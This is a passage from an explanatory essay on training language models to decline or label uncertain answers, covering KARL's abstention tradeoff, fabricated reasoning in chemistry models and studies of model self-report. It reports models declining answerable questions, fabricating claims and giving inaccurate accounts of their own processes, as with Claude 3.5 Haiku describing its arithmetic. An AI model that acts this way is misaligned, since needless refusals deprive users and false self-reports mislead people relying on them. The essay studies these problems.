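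KARL's caution also means it gives fewer correct answers, which the comparison with instructions doesn't show. The model trained only to be right correctly answered 13.6 more questions in every 100 than KARL. If the two were equally accurate on the questions KARL attempted, the other model would have been right on about a third of the questions KARL declined. Declining those questions is sensible if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good.

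What KARL calls the "knowledge boundary" actually separates questions the model sometimes gets right from questions it doesn't. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and Gao and colleagues would then count the question as known. A model that places Lindgren in Sweden because of her name would earn the full reward. It could learn to decline to answer about Jansson only if something other than her name set her apart.

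Training can also reward the reasoning itself. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* found that, in one series of chemistry models, 34.7 per cent of the original model's claims were fabricated. Fine-tuning reduced this to 22.1 per cent, and rewarding only the final answer left it at 22.6 per cent. The rate fell to 4.3 per cent when the reward also depended on whether the claims in the reasoning were supported.

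### Whether a model can label its own answers

When a model refuses to answer, the user loses a guess that might have been useful. The model could instead give the guess and label it as one, if it could reliably report whether it had recalled or inferred the answer.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested something similar with words instead of facts. They gave six open models a definition and asked for the word. When a model had failed 21 times, they checked whether it could pick the word out of four options. For English words, it could in 11 cases for every one in which it couldn't. Giving the models the correct first letter also raised their success rate by 50 points compared with simply trying again. The models could therefore retrieve many of the missing words with a hint, though the letter may have worked partly by helping them search for a word that fitted.

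The models could also answer that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. These answers showed no clear relation to whether the model recognised the word (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no relation; 95 per cent interval 0.75 to 1.50). How often a model gave them depended mostly on its family. In a wider test of 14 models on the English words, Gemma 3 27B gave 4 such answers and Mistral 7B gave 1,468.

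This experiment concerned words the models failed to produce, and nobody had trained them to make the reports, so it doesn't rule out useful labels on answers they do give. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what a model says about itself describes other models about as well as it describes that model. A model that adds "I remember this" may be repeating what models generally say about such questions, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added two numbers by the method taught in school.

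Xia and colleagues found that signals such as how much a model's answers varied when a question was repeated, or a probe on its hidden states, separated failures from successes better than chance, while the model's stated confidence did not. But no signal reliably showed whether a failure involved a word the model could recognise.

Developers could try using invented people to train a model to label its answers as recalled or inferred. They would reward it for marking a person's birthplace as recalled if the training text had stated it, and as inferred if not. People with and without a stated birthplace would have to be equally familiar to the model. Otherwise, it could learn to mark every answer about a familiar person as recalled, including an inferred answer such as "Sweden" for Tove Jansson.
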